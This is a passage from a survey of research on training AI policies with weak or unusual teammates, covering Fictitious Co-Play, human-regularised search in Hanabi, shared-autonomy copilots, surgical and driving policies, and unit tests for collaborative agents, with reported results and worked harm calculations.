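Strouse and colleagues get weak partners at no extra cost, by saving policies before they finish learning. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, is the one whose success in Overcooked challenged training with clones. It has three steps:

1. Train 32 policies by self-play. They differ only in their random starting point, which leads them to different conventions.
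2. Save each policy three times: before any training, when it earns half of its final reward, and at the end. These saved copies are called checkpoints.
3. Freeze all 96 checkpoints and train a new policy with them, drawing one at random as the partner for each episode.

The new policy has a memory, so it can adjust to its partner within an episode.

To test whether the weaker partners matter, Strouse and colleagues trained another policy with only the 32 finished partners. They trained a third policy with 32 finished partners whose networks differed in size and in whether they had memory. The table shows the average number of soups per episode across the five kitchens.

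| Test partner | Trained with all three stages | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human clone | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play policies | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Dropping the early checkpoints cut the score with untrained partners by almost 90%, as expected for a policy that had never trained with an unskilled one. More surprisingly, it also cut the score with skilled partners by more than a third. Early checkpoints may also teach a policy to do every job in the kitchen and to cope with disorder that skilled partners never create. Dropping them also reduced the number of partners from 96 to 32, which may explain some of the loss. Varying the networks recovered part of the loss without adding any partners, so other kinds of variety help too.

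The result held with people. Each of the 114 participants played 20 one-minute episodes with the different kinds of policy in random order, and stated a preference after every second episode. Teams delivered significantly more soups when the policy had trained with early checkpoints ($p < 0.001$). Fictitious Co-Play also moved more than the other policies in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests it spent less time stuck behind people. It used the two cooking pots about as evenly as people did, whereas the other policies mostly used one.

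### Whether a half-trained network errs like a beginner

Early versions of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learns by self-play, do not play like human beginners. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested how well eight versions from different points in its training predicted human moves. If an early version played like a beginner, it should predict beginners' moves better than experts' moves, and better than a later version does. Leela's accuracy hardly changed with the strength of the human player. The weakest version matched at most 26.3% of moves in any rating band, while the strongest matched up to 46%.

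The Maia network cloned from players rated about 1100 chose the same move as the strongest Leela 57% of the time, but matched the weakest Leela only 32% of the time. Weak human players therefore choose moves more like a superhuman program than like a half-trained one. This makes sense because a beginner knows the rules and the obvious replies, such as recapturing a piece, while an early network still plays many moves almost at random.

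Chess websites weaken the program Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, and this handicap had a similar defect. All 15 limited versions matched strong players' moves better than weak players', so the limit made the program easier to beat without making it play more like a beginner.

Overcooked does not seem to have had a comparable test. An early checkpoint may be closer to human play there, because people and some poorly trained policies both stand still a lot. But a human beginner may also learn one job before the others, and *PopGen* (2026) uses scripted partners that do only part of the work to show that Fictitious Co-Play handles such partners badly. When a partner put onions in the pot but never started it cooking, the Fictitious Co-Play policy fetched a dish about once per episode and never started the pot either, so no soup was made. The policy was also mostly inactive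 with partners that served soup but never fetched an onion, while *PopGen*'s method put about five onions in the pot per episode with those partners.

Simmons and colleagues also object that checkpoints differ fundamentally from human teammates. In their landing game, policies trained with checkpoints scored 47.6 points lower with partners made by other methods than with unfamiliar checkpoints. But policies trained with delayed surrogates did no better than those trained with checkpoints when both were tested with the same 30 unfamiliar partners. They plan a study with 100 people, which should show whether human-like limits help with human teammates.

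Half-trained partners can evidently be useful for training even if they aren't good models of people, but the resemblance matters more for testing. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still uses checkpoints to get partners of different skill levels, and tests the trained policy with new partners made the same way. A high score in such a test shows that a policy can handle unfamiliar half-trained networks, but it is only weak evidence that the policy can handle human beginners.

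### Search that stays close to human play

Human-regularised search strengthens a clone while penalising moves that people would be unlikely to choose. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build teammates for two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own, in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*.

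The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5, and each correctly played card earns a point, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or point out all the cards of one colour or number in the other player's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens. Giving a hint uses one token, and discarding a card or completing a colour restores one. The team also has three lives and loses one each time a player plays a wrong card. If it loses all three, its score drops to zero.

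Hu and colleagues first cloned players from about 235,000 games on BoardGameArena, a board game website. These games averaged 15.88 points, but two copies of the clone playing together averaged 19.72. The researchers attribute this partly to the clone always taking its most probable move. The copies also share every convention, unlike strangers on the website.

To improve on the clone, a search estimates $Q(a)$, the points the team can expect if the player takes action $a$ now. A second network guesses which cards the player may be holding, and the program plays out thousands of possible continuations. The probability of choosing $a$ is then

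$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,\exp\!\left[\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how closely the player follows the clone. Suppose the clone gives a safe discard a probability of 80% and a clever hint 20%, and the search estimates 18 points for the discard and 20 for the hint. The player then chooses the hint with probability 23% at $\lambda = 10$, 40% at $\lambda = 2$ and 65% at $\lambda = 1$. A very large $\lambda$ reproduces the clone, and with $\lambda$ close to zero, the player always chooses the move with the highest estimate. The player gets stronger as $\lambda$ falls, but below a certain value its moves become less human.

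This search is part of the first of three steps in Hu and colleagues' method. They generated 250,000 games in which each player drew its own $\lambda$ from values around 1, 2, 5 and 10, which took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. They then trained a new network on those games with $\lambda$ as an input, which produced a surrogate with an adjustable level of skill.

In the second step, they trained a best response to this surrogate, drawing a new $\lambda$ for it in each game. An ordinary best response may find odd moves that happen to make its partner play better, so they penalised moves that the original clone considered unlikely. The policy chooses the action with the highest value of

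$$Q(a) + 0.1\,\log \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)$$

If the clone gives one move a probability of 50% and another 0.1%, the unlikely move has to be worth at least 0.62 points more to be chosen. This favours human habits when moves are nearly tied, but a clearly better move is still chosen.

| Average score | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with itself | 21.81 | 22.06 | 22.66 |
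| Surrogate with the best response | 22.99 | 23.10 | 23.34 |

The self-play scores rise as $\lambda$ falls, as intended, but they span less than one point. Even the weakest surrogate scored two points more than the clone and six more than the average recorded game. Hu and colleagues wanted surrogates ranging from average to exceptional players, but by these scores all of them were strong and differed only slightly in skill. The formula can't easily produce average players, because the search always shifts probability towards better moves. Simulating a beginner would require starting from a clone of beginners, and perhaps using no search.

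The third step is a search during the game itself, to handle situations that did not occur in the policy's training. It uses the first formula again, with the best response in place of the clone and $\lambda$ set to 2. If two moves differ by 0.2 points, the search changes their relative odds by only about 10%. If a move would lose the last life and with it 15 points, the search divides its relative odds by about 1,800. The search therefore has little effect on most decisions but prevents disasters that it can detect. Its forecasts are based on the surrogate's play, so they can still be wrong when the partner plays unusually.

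### How the Hanabi teammates did with people

Hu and colleagues compared the finished policy with a plain best response to the original clone. The best response scored 23.19 with the clone, which scored only 19.72 with itself. They suspected that the best response had learned to exploit the clone's peculiarities.

Fifty-six players of all levels each played one game with each policy and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. Nobody could chat, and both policies paused before moving so that players couldn't easily tell them from people. The table gives the average scores with standard errors.

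| Player's own description | Players | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the three-step policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |
| All | 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

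Both policies tended to do better than human experts with players below expert level, while experts did best with one another. This pattern is far from certain. With beginners, the three-step policy led the human experts by 5.35 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 if the two averages were independent. On the same assumption, its overall lead of 2.64 points has a standard error of about 2, so even showing that it outperforms experts with mixed partners would take more games. The two policies did not differ significantly.

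The trend may also be due to conventions rather than skill. Hu and colleagues point out that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, which they learn from forums and chat groups. A hint that is clear to another expert may mislead a beginner. The clone's data came from a website where few of these experts play, so the clone's conventions probably suited the other players better. When an expert is paired with a beginner, the low score reflects their mismatched conventions as well as the beginner's mistakes.

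A second experiment used only expert partners and included many more games. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two policies, and earned 60 cents a point. The three-step policy averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, and the plain best response averaged 21.21 over 111 ($p = 0.097$). The three-step policy reached the full 25 points in 32% of games, compared with 23% for the plain best response ($p = 0.058$). These results suggest that stronger surrogates help a policy work with strong players, but neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Since the study did not test the three steps separately, the search during play might also explain the gain.

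### A poor player or a player with other aims

Delay, checkpoints and search all vary how well a surrogate earns the game's reward, so they leave out people with other aims, such as the tomato cook in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, whose soup the AI spoiled with onions. An early Fictitious Co-Play checkpoint in that kitchen still makes onion soup, only less well, so training with it doesn't prepare a policy for someone who wants tomatoes.

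The paper's alternative, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each surrogate a reward of its own:

$$R_w = w_1 \phi_1 + w_2 \phi_2 + \dots + w_m \phi_m$$

Each $\phi$ records whether some event occurred, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each weight $w$ sets how much the surrogate is rewarded or penalised for it. The researchers draw the weights at random and train the surrogate to maximise $R_w$ alongside a partner that maximises the game's reward. They then discard surrogates that behave too much alike, add others trained on the game's reward, and train the final policy with the mixture.

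Any fixed way of playing is provably optimal under some hidden reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that, for the same reason, an observer can explain any behaviour by some set of preferences. The method could therefore in principle represent every teammate that doesn't adapt, including an incompetent one. In practice, it covers only the preferences that the designer's list of events can express.

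Tests with human clones barely showed the benefit of training with hidden preferences. In Counter Circuit, the policy scored about 107, while a rival trained without them scored about 110. With a scripted partner that put only tomatoes in the pot, the policy scored 277.9, compared with 15.6 for Fictitious Co-Play. Sixty volunteers, split among five kitchens, then played with the policies. In the tomato kitchen, the new policy put a wrong ingredient into a part-filled pot 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 for Fictitious Co-Play. It correctly added tomatoes to a part-filled pot 1.41 times per game, which Fictitious Co-Play never did. With people who preferred onions, the two policies scored almost the same, so preparing for other preferences did little harm.

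These results also complicate sorting recordings by skill. The scripted tomato cook's team scores 16 or 278 points, depending on the partner. If a researcher measured skill by the first pairing, the cook would look very unskilled. A clone of the lowest-scoring players would then combine people who can't make soup with people who can but avoid onions, and a policy trained with that clone would learn not to rely on either group.

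## How a teammate's skill changes the harm done

A policy that has learned not to rely on its teammates may get less reward than it could, but it may also hurt fewer of them. How much it relies on them depends on their skill and on the penalty for hurting them. An invented example shows how skill and the penalty interact.

Suppose a tank has a chance to fire at an enemy past a teammate. The teammate clears the line of fire in time with probability $p$, which stands for skill in this illustration. To keep the sums simple, every shot earns 1 point, and a shot that hits the teammate also costs $c$ points. The average value of a shot is then

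$$1 - c(1 - p)$$

Holding fire earns nothing, so firing pays when $p$ is above $1 - 1/c$.

With $c = 5$, firing gains points on average if the teammate clears the line of fire more than 80% of the time. A policy trained with an expert who clears it 95% of the time learns to fire. It averages 0.75 points a shot and hits the expert with 5% of its shots. When paired with a novice who clears the line 60% of the time, the same policy keeps firing, hits the novice with 40% of its shots and loses an average of 1 point a shot.

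The result is different if the policy trains from scratch with each teammate. A slightly more skilled teammate can then come to much more harm. At $p = 0.78$, a shot loses 0.1 points on average, so the policy learns not to fire and never hits anyone. At $p = 0.82$, a shot gains 0.1 points on average, so the policy fires and hits the teammate 18% of the time.

| How often the teammate clears the line | Hits per chance to fire, policy trained with the expert | Hits per chance to fire, policy retrained with this teammate |
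|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 82% | 18% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

The position of the jump depends on the penalty $c$ for destroying an ally. The illustrative TanksWorld reward from Rivera and colleagues uses $c = 1$. At that value, the policy fires beside any teammate who ever clears the line, and harm falls steadily as skill rises. If $c = 20$, the policy fires only beside teammates who clear the line more than 95% of the time.

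*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar choice that drivers often face, between a safe action that earns less reward and a risky one that earns more if the vehicles coordinate. If coordination fails, the risky action makes a crash more likely.

### Three routes to harm

A less skilled teammate can add to the harm in three ways:

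1. The teammate's own errors do damage, as when a novice shoots an ally.
2. The policy relies on skill that the teammate lacks, as when it fires on the assumption that the novice will move.
3. The teammate's errors lead to situations that the policy never met in training. A novice might get stuck sideways between two rocks, and a policy that has never met a stationary ally in such a gap might ram it.

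Retraining the policy with the novice would leave the first route open but should close much of the other two. This suggests a way to measure them. Write $H(\pi, h)$ for the expected harm when policy $\pi$ plays with teammate $h$. Let $\pi_E$ be the policy trained with the expert $E$, and $\pi_N$ the policy trained with the novice $N$. When the novice replaces the expert, the extra harm is

$$H(\pi_E, N) - H(\pi_E, E) = \underbrace{H(\pi_N, N) - H(\pi_E, E)}_{\text{remains after retraining}} + \underbrace{H(\pi_E, N) - H(\pi_N, N)}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

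In the example with $c = 5$, the extra harm is $0.40 - 0.05 = 0.35$ hits per chance to fire. The part that remains after retraining is $0 - 0.05 = -0.05$, and the mismatch is $0.40 - 0 = 0.40$. The mismatch is larger than the extra harm because a policy trained with the novice would have held its fire.

A mismatched teammate exposes the policy to two sources of harm, because the policy relies on skill the teammate lacks and also meets unfamiliar situations. To separate the two, researchers would have to check how common each harmful situation was in training. In common situations, the policy probably relied on the missing skill, while in rare ones it may never have learned how to act.

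Few experiments include all three pairings required for this calculation and also count the harm done. The Hanabi trials, for instance, grouped people by skill but recorded only points.

### When the pilot's errors reach the controls

A person's errors can do harm most directly when the person and the policy steer the same machine. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this arrangement with Lunar Lander, a video game in which a pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags. Their learned policy, the copilot, receives the pilot's command and chooses the craft's action. It does not observe where the flags are, so it needs the pilot's commands to find the landing site.

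The copilot estimates the future reward of six possible actions. From those that are good enough, it picks the one most like the pilot's command. On a scale where the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1, an action is good enough if it scores at least $1 - \alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the copilot always takes the action it rates best, and at $\alpha = 1$ the pilot has full control. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the copilot overrules only commands that score below 0.4.

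Reddy and colleagues deliberately gave their simulated pilots different weaknesses. The laggy pilot flies optimally except that, at each step, it repeats its last action with probability 0.85. It therefore holds each action for at least 0.13 seconds on average. The noisy pilot acts at random 30% of the time. The sensor pilot fires the side thrusters to move towards the flags, but it ignores gravity and never uses the main engine. A fourth pilot does nothing. Each copilot trained with the pilot it flew with in this comparison:

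| Pilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot | Successful landings with copilot | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 75% | 19% | 29% | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 70% | 16% | 24% | 0.5 |
| Sensor | 100% | 65% | 6% | 0.2 |
| Does nothing | – | 16% | 3% | 0 |

With a copilot, the laggy and noisy pilots crashed about as often as the idle pilot, which did nothing. The sensor pilot crashed four times as often as the idle pilot, although neither could land the craft alone. The harm therefore depends on what an unskilled pilot does as well as on its level of skill.

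The sensor pilot may have crashed because its copilot learned less from a pilot that so rarely led it to a successful landing. A mismatch between the two can't explain the crashes, because the copilot had trained with that pilot. Too much freedom for the pilot is also unlikely to be the cause, since the sensor pilot had less freedom than the laggy and noisy ones. The different values of $\alpha$ still prevent a clean comparison of the pilots' skill.

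Reddy and colleagues then tested 12 people, who each flew 30 times alone and 30 times with a copilot. The copilot first trained without a pilot and then adjusted to each person's flying. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.6 but gave the copilot full control whenever the person pressed no keys. They also strengthened the lander's legs because the normal game was too hard for people.

All 12 participants landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. But every team also succeeded more often and crashed more often than the copilot flying alone ($p < 0.01$ for each comparison), so adding a person made the task possible but increased the harm.

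Some of those extra crashes may have little to do with poor skill. A copilot that doesn't know where to land can avoid crashing by not landing. In the simulated test with an idle pilot, 82% of flights ended in neither a crash nor a successful landing. A person directs the craft to a landing site, which leads to more landing attempts and more chances to crash. The experiment suggests that the person's errors were partly responsible for the extra crashes, but it doesn't separate those errors from this effect or compare skilled participants with unskilled ones.

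A test with a real quadrotor drone showed the same pattern. Four people had to land it on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. The copilot could find the pad but didn't know which object the person had to film. Teams of a person and the copilot succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they also crashed more often. Landing outside the pad counted as a crash, so some of these crashes may have caused no damage.

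*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) reports a similar trade-off with eight people in Lunar Lander. They landed successfully in 14% of attempts alone and 68.2% with a copilot. Keeping the crash rate down to 3.6% meant giving up some of the person's control and some successful landings.

### A copilot trained with a different pilot

Reddy and colleagues also paired copilots with simulated pilots they had not trained with. The copilot trained with the sensor pilot landed successfully in 46% of flights with that pilot, while no other copilot exceeded 10%. The laggy pilot did about equally well with every copilot, succeeding in 29% to 38% of flights, even when the copilot had trained without any pilot.

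This looks more like a difference in convention than in skill. The laggy and noisy pilots are degraded versions of an optimal pilot, so their commands are roughly what the craft should do. The sensor pilot's commands only indicate the direction of the landing site, and a copilot has to learn to interpret them that way. A weak pilot with familiar habits may be easier to help than one whose commands follow a different convention. These tests measured successful landings, so they don't show whether a mismatch also caused more crashes.

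Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, describe a copilot for which a mismatch could well cause crashes. It adds a correction to the pilot's command. Training makes the corrections as small as possible while keeping the average reward for safe flying above a threshold $d$:

$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r, \pi_h}\big[\lVert a_r \rVert\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_r) > d$$

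Here $\pi_r$ is the copilot, $\pi_h$ is the pilot, $a_r$ is the correction, and $J$ is the average total reward. The reward covers requirements common to every task, such as not crashing, but not where the pilot wants to go.

The safety threshold applies to an average over flights with the training pilot, so it holds only for that pilot. The copilot is also trained to keep its corrections small. If the training pilot needs little help, the copilot learns to give little, and its corrections may be too small for a worse pilot.

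Schaff and Walter's copilot greatly improved performance and reduced catastrophic failures in tests with people and with deliberately handicapped simulated pilots. Comparing a pilot's crash rate with a copilot trained for someone else to the rate with one trained for that pilot would show how much protection the pilot loses from the mismatch.

*To the Noise and Back* (2023) varies skill more systematically. Its simulated pilots are copies of one expert, altered to either repeat the previous action or act at random with a probability that the researchers vary widely. The copilot trains without a pilot, so it can't learn to depend on a particular partner, which makes the design well suited to studying the pilot's own errors. But these pilots err only by chance, whereas Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people's errors are mostly habitual.

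### Two surgical roles with different training partners

Policies that learn together can have very different experience of weak teammates. In *Cooperative Assistance in Robotic Surgery through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues (2021) trained two policies for one step in a simulated gallbladder removal. The first controls a gripper that lifts the gallbladder to expose a target. The second controls a cauter, a hook that cuts tissue with heat, and must touch the target without hitting the liver or the gallbladder. Both policies lose reward for collisions.

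The researchers then replaced one policy at a time with a person. The participants were an expert surgeon with six years of experience, a surgical resident and a medical student. During practice, the learned gripper policy worked well with people of all three skill levels controlling the cauter. The learned cauter policy sometimes could not recover when the person controlling the gripper did something unexpected.

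Scheikl and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the policies learned. The cauter can't do much until the gripper exposes the target, so it only improved significantly once the gripper was fairly competent. By then the gripper had worked with a cauter that moved almost at random, and it later worked with better ones. The cauter, however, had little useful practice with a bad gripper. Strouse and colleagues' early checkpoints gave their Overcooked policy a range of partners similar to the gripper's.

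The explanation is plausible, and it shows how a policy can come to depend on a skilled teammate even in self-taught teams. But the observation comes from practice sessions, and Scheikl and colleagues don't report how many recoveries failed. The two jobs also differ, because a gripper mainly has to lift and then wait, which may be easier to do well whatever the partner does.

In the measured trials, every team with a person in it completed the task in all ten attempts. The two learned policies together succeeded in 99.8% of 500 attempts. The average number of simulation steps with a collision, added up across all kinds of collision, was as follows:

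| Team | Steps with a collision per trial |
|---|---|
| Two learned policies | 0.4 |
| Learned cauter, person at the gripper (three teams) | 0.1, 0.4 and 2.1 |
| Learned gripper, person at the cauter (three teams) | 1.1, 1.8 and 7.8 |
| People only (three teams) | 4.9, 14.1 and 19.8 |

Teams that included the cauter policy, the less tolerant one, generally had fewer collisions. The people had practised until they stopped improving, so they had probably learned how to avoid disrupting it. A test that begins after practice can therefore miss a policy's weakness with unfamiliar partners, which would still affect someone who first works with the policy in an operating theatre.

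The collision counts are also too sparse to rank people by skill. The average of 7.8 has a standard deviation of 23.4, exactly three times as large. With ten trials, that can happen only if all the collisions occurred in one trial. The cauter touched the liver for 78 steps, or 2.6 seconds, in that trial and never touched it in the other nine.

It is also unclear whether surgical experience amounts to skill in this task. The expert, who had to switch between the two instruments, took longer than the resident and student did together and had the highest collision average. The study had only one person at each level of training, so its results suggest that the partner matters but can't show how harm changes with skill.

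### Robots that carry on with their plan

The learned cauter had trouble recovering from unexpected behaviour. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of problem directly. It puts a robot arm beside a simulated human in 13 tasks. In some, the human shows the robot what to do with a gesture or demonstration. In others, the two work together, for instance to hand over an object. In the rest, the human disrupts the robot's work.

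Liu and colleagues tested three robot-control models, each trained further on 50 examples of every task. The models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. For testing, the researchers kept ten other examples of each task in which the human's movements and timing were different.

| What the human does | Success rate | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives cues | 43–53% | 0.98–0.99 |
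| Works with the robot | 37–50% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Disrupts the task | 10% | 0.72–0.74 |

All three models succeeded 10% of the time when the human interfered. The robots often continued with their original plan, which brought them too close to the person or left the task in the wrong state. They always performed the steps in the correct order, so they had learned the procedure but not when to abandon it.

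The fall in the safety score is harder to interpret because the score combines collisions and contact with how well the robot recovers. Suppose it averages four equally weighted parts, and recovery scores 0.10 while the other three score 0.95. The average is about 0.74, even if the robot collides no more often than before. The low scores therefore show a safety problem in a broad sense, but they don't measure how much more often the robots hit people.

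A small test with a real robot arm supports the idea that unfamiliarity was part of the cause. A model trained on 20 real demonstrations of a task involving interference failed all ten attempts. After further training on simulated versions of the task, it succeeded in four. The extra examples may also have improved its general handling of objects, since performance rose in the two tasks without interference too.

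HRIBench varies the person's role but not their skill. A person who blocks a robot may be competent and doing it on purpose, but a beginner who reaches for the wrong object at the wrong moment could create much the same situation. If a robot ignores deliberate interference, there is little reason to expect it to notice accidental interference.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Out*, tested partners who were unfamiliar but not disruptive. Two players move furniture-like objects through narrow spaces in a physically realistic simulation. The researchers recorded 36 people, split them into two groups and cloned policies from each. A diffusion policy completed 32% of deliveries with partners cloned from its own group, but 26% with partners cloned from the other. The groups were not sorted by ability, so the loss reflects different behaviour rather than lower skill.

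Kang and colleagues then paired policies with 32 other people. Many participants complained that the AI held on to an item instead of passing it, which made the two players keep colliding. The rate of this failure was 80% with the diffusion policy and 34% with the researchers' own method, which predicts the results of several possible actions before choosing one. In a game these collisions mostly waste effort, but a robot that failed to let go of a heavy object in a doorway could hurt someone.

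### Road users who do not make way

Two people who meet in a corridor usually both step aside a little. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) measured how much people and robots each contributed to avoiding the other at two research sites. At both sites, people contributed significantly less than the robot ($p < 0.001$). At one site, they were on average not even minimally cooperative.

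One of the planning methods, CoHAN, assumes that people and robots cooperate equally. Another, HST, did better, and the researchers believe this is because its training data included people who don't cooperate or do less than their share. They also suspect that people found the smaller of the two robots easier to ignore. If a robot relies on a pedestrian to move and the pedestrian ignores it, the danger is the same as in the line-of-fire example, even though the pedestrian isn't unskilled.

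Researchers can measure this kind of reliance in driving simulators. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained policies on 200 nine-second traffic scenes recorded on real roads. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road. They then tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. Either the policy drove all the cars, or it drove one while the others repeated their recorded movements.

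| Policy | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Behaviour clone | 14.1% | 14.4% |

A policy trained by plain self-play collided three times as often with recorded human drivers as with copies of itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest that cars driven by copies may come much closer to one another than human comfort and reaction times would allow. Human-regularised training, which penalises a policy for departing from a clone of human drivers, cut the rise in collision rate when recorded drivers replaced copies from 18 percentage points to 8. The clone collided about as often with either kind of partner. It had never trained with copies of itself, so it couldn't have learned to rely on them. But it also left the road most often and reached its destination in fewer than half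 of the scenes.

More than 70% of the cars' routes never crossed another car's path, so the overall rates understate how often cars collide when drivers have to coordinate. In the training scenes, cars driven by the plain self-play policy collided with recorded drivers in 40% to 65% of cases where their paths crossed at least one other. The human-regularised policy's collision rate stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate when driving with copies of itself.

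The researchers also trained a policy without human regularisation directly against the recorded drivers, so the earlier calculation can be repeated with real figures. This policy collided with recorded drivers in 19.5% of cases. The self-play policy's collision rate rose from 8.9% with copies of itself to 27.3% with recorded drivers, an increase of 18.4 points. Of that increase, $19.5 - 8.9 = 10.6$ points remained after training with recorded drivers, and $27.3 - 19.5 = 7.8$ points came from the mismatch between training and test partners. The 10.6 is probably too high, because the policies were still improving when training ended.

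Results from much longer training support that suspicion. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used a faster simulator to train policies for 20 billion steps, compared with 140 million in the earlier work. It also subtracted a point for a collision or leaving the road. Policies trained by plain self-play now collided in 1.0% of cases with copies of themselves and 2.7% with recorded road users.

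Cornelisse and colleagues separately counted the collisions that the policy caused. A recorded car can't brake, so it may hit the policy's car from behind, which a real driver would try to avoid. The plain self-play policy was at fault in 2.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for policies trained directly against the recordings. The right training partners could therefore have prevented nearly all of the at-fault collisions. In this experiment, the mismatch between the self-play partners and the recorded drivers mattered far more than any danger the recorded drivers posed by themselves.

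Policies trained with the recordings caused more collisions when they drove beside copies of themselves, at a rate of 0.8% to 1.2%. The recorded drivers never react, so these policies had no practice with drivers who do. Human-regularised self-play with 30 minutes of recorded driving did well in both tests. Its policy collided in 0.2% of cases with copies of itself and was at fault for a collision in 0.7% of cases with recorded road users.

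The number of collisions is also a poor measure of their severity, which Cornelisse and colleagues estimated from the change in a vehicle's speed on impact. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when that change exceeds 15 miles per hour. With plain self-play, 23.3% of at-fault collisions exceeded this threshold, compared with 2.0% for a human-regularised policy.

The lower harm may come partly from general caution rather than from a better understanding of human drivers. The plain self-play policy finished its trips in 38 steps on average, while the human-regularised one took 64. A slower car has more time to respond to anyone, and hits them less hard if it responds too late. Even the human-regularised policies were at fault in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases in the 200 most difficult interactive scenes.

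The recordings don't vary driver skill in a controlled way. A recorded driver never reacts to the learned policy, which makes them the least skilled partner possible in that respect, but they are otherwise an ordinary person driving competently on real roads. Results with these recordings therefore show what happens when a policy relies on others to make way, but not what happens when another driver brakes too hard, drifts out of a lane or turns in front of traffic by mistake.

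Valiente and colleagues vary the behaviour of their simulated human drivers from conservative to aggressive. They treat this as a personal trait, separate from selfishness. It is also separate from skill, since an aggressive driver may have excellent control of a car. Testing a policy across the whole range from conservative to aggressive would still leave out the careful beginner who stalls in the middle of a junction.

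## Testing a policy with unusual teammates

A beginner who stalls in the middle of a junction may turn up in one drive in a thousand, so handling that drive badly hardly changes a policy's average score over ordinary drives. Suppose a policy scores 200 points in a normal game but zero in the one game in 1,000 when its teammate stops playing. Its average is 199.8. A test of 100 random games has only about a 10% chance of including a bad game, but if 10,000 people each play one game a day, about ten will have a bad game every day.

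Tests with people don't easily solve this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) reports that players in early trials differed so much that only a huge sample would have been informative. People also change how they play once they have an AI teammate, so games recorded beforehand contain the wrong mix of situations.

Knott and colleagues instead borrow the unit test from software engineering, in which a programmer picks an awkward input, writes down the correct output and checks that the program produces it. They start a game of Overcooked at a chosen awkward moment and check whether the policy does the sensible thing within a time limit.

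### Three kinds of test

The first kind of test puts the policy in an unusual state where the right move is the same whoever the partner is. In one example, the partner already holds a plate, a pot needs an onion, and the policy is in the best position to fetch one. Other tests clutter the counters or start with the policy holding the wrong object.

In tests with an unusual teammate, the right move depends on what the teammate is doing. A teammate carrying a finished soup may keep walking towards the serving counter without giving way, so the policy has to step aside. A teammate may also block a dispenser, in which case the policy has to take what it needs from a counter instead.

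The memory tests use two teammates that the policy can recognise only from earlier play. One has stopped playing, perhaps because the person has left the keyboard, and the other acts at random. A single view of the kitchen looks the same whether the inactive partner has gone or is about to move, but a policy that remembers the last few seconds can work out that it should deliver the soup itself.

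Knott and colleagues wrote ten types of test. Each has several starting positions, because a learned policy may pass a test from one square and fail it from the next. They also played alongside trained policies to look for new weaknesses. They dropped any situation without an obvious right answer, such as one where either cook could reasonably fetch the plate or the onion. This makes scoring simple, but it leaves out many situations where teammates' preferences or conventions clash. The tests mainly cover teammates who are absent, clumsy or in the way.

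Participants in the human study for *CooT* (2025) ran into these problems and complained of AI partners that blocked their path or stood idle while both ovens held finished soup.

### A teammate written by hand

Knott and colleagues also wrote an explicit behaviour model of a human cook. At each step, the model lists the jobs that need doing, such as putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup, picks one, and then picks a movement towards it. Its main settings are below, with the ranges the researchers used to create varied teammates.

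| Setting | What it controls | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | How many jobs ahead the model plans | 1 to 4 |
| Greed | Chance of taking the most urgent job instead of planning for both cooks | 0 to 1 |
| Attention | Chance of allowing for the job the partner seems to be doing | 0 to 1 |
| Pausing | Chance of doing nothing at a given step | Within 0.2 of the value fitted to people |
| Thinking | Extra pauses after finishing part of a job | 0 to 0.4 |
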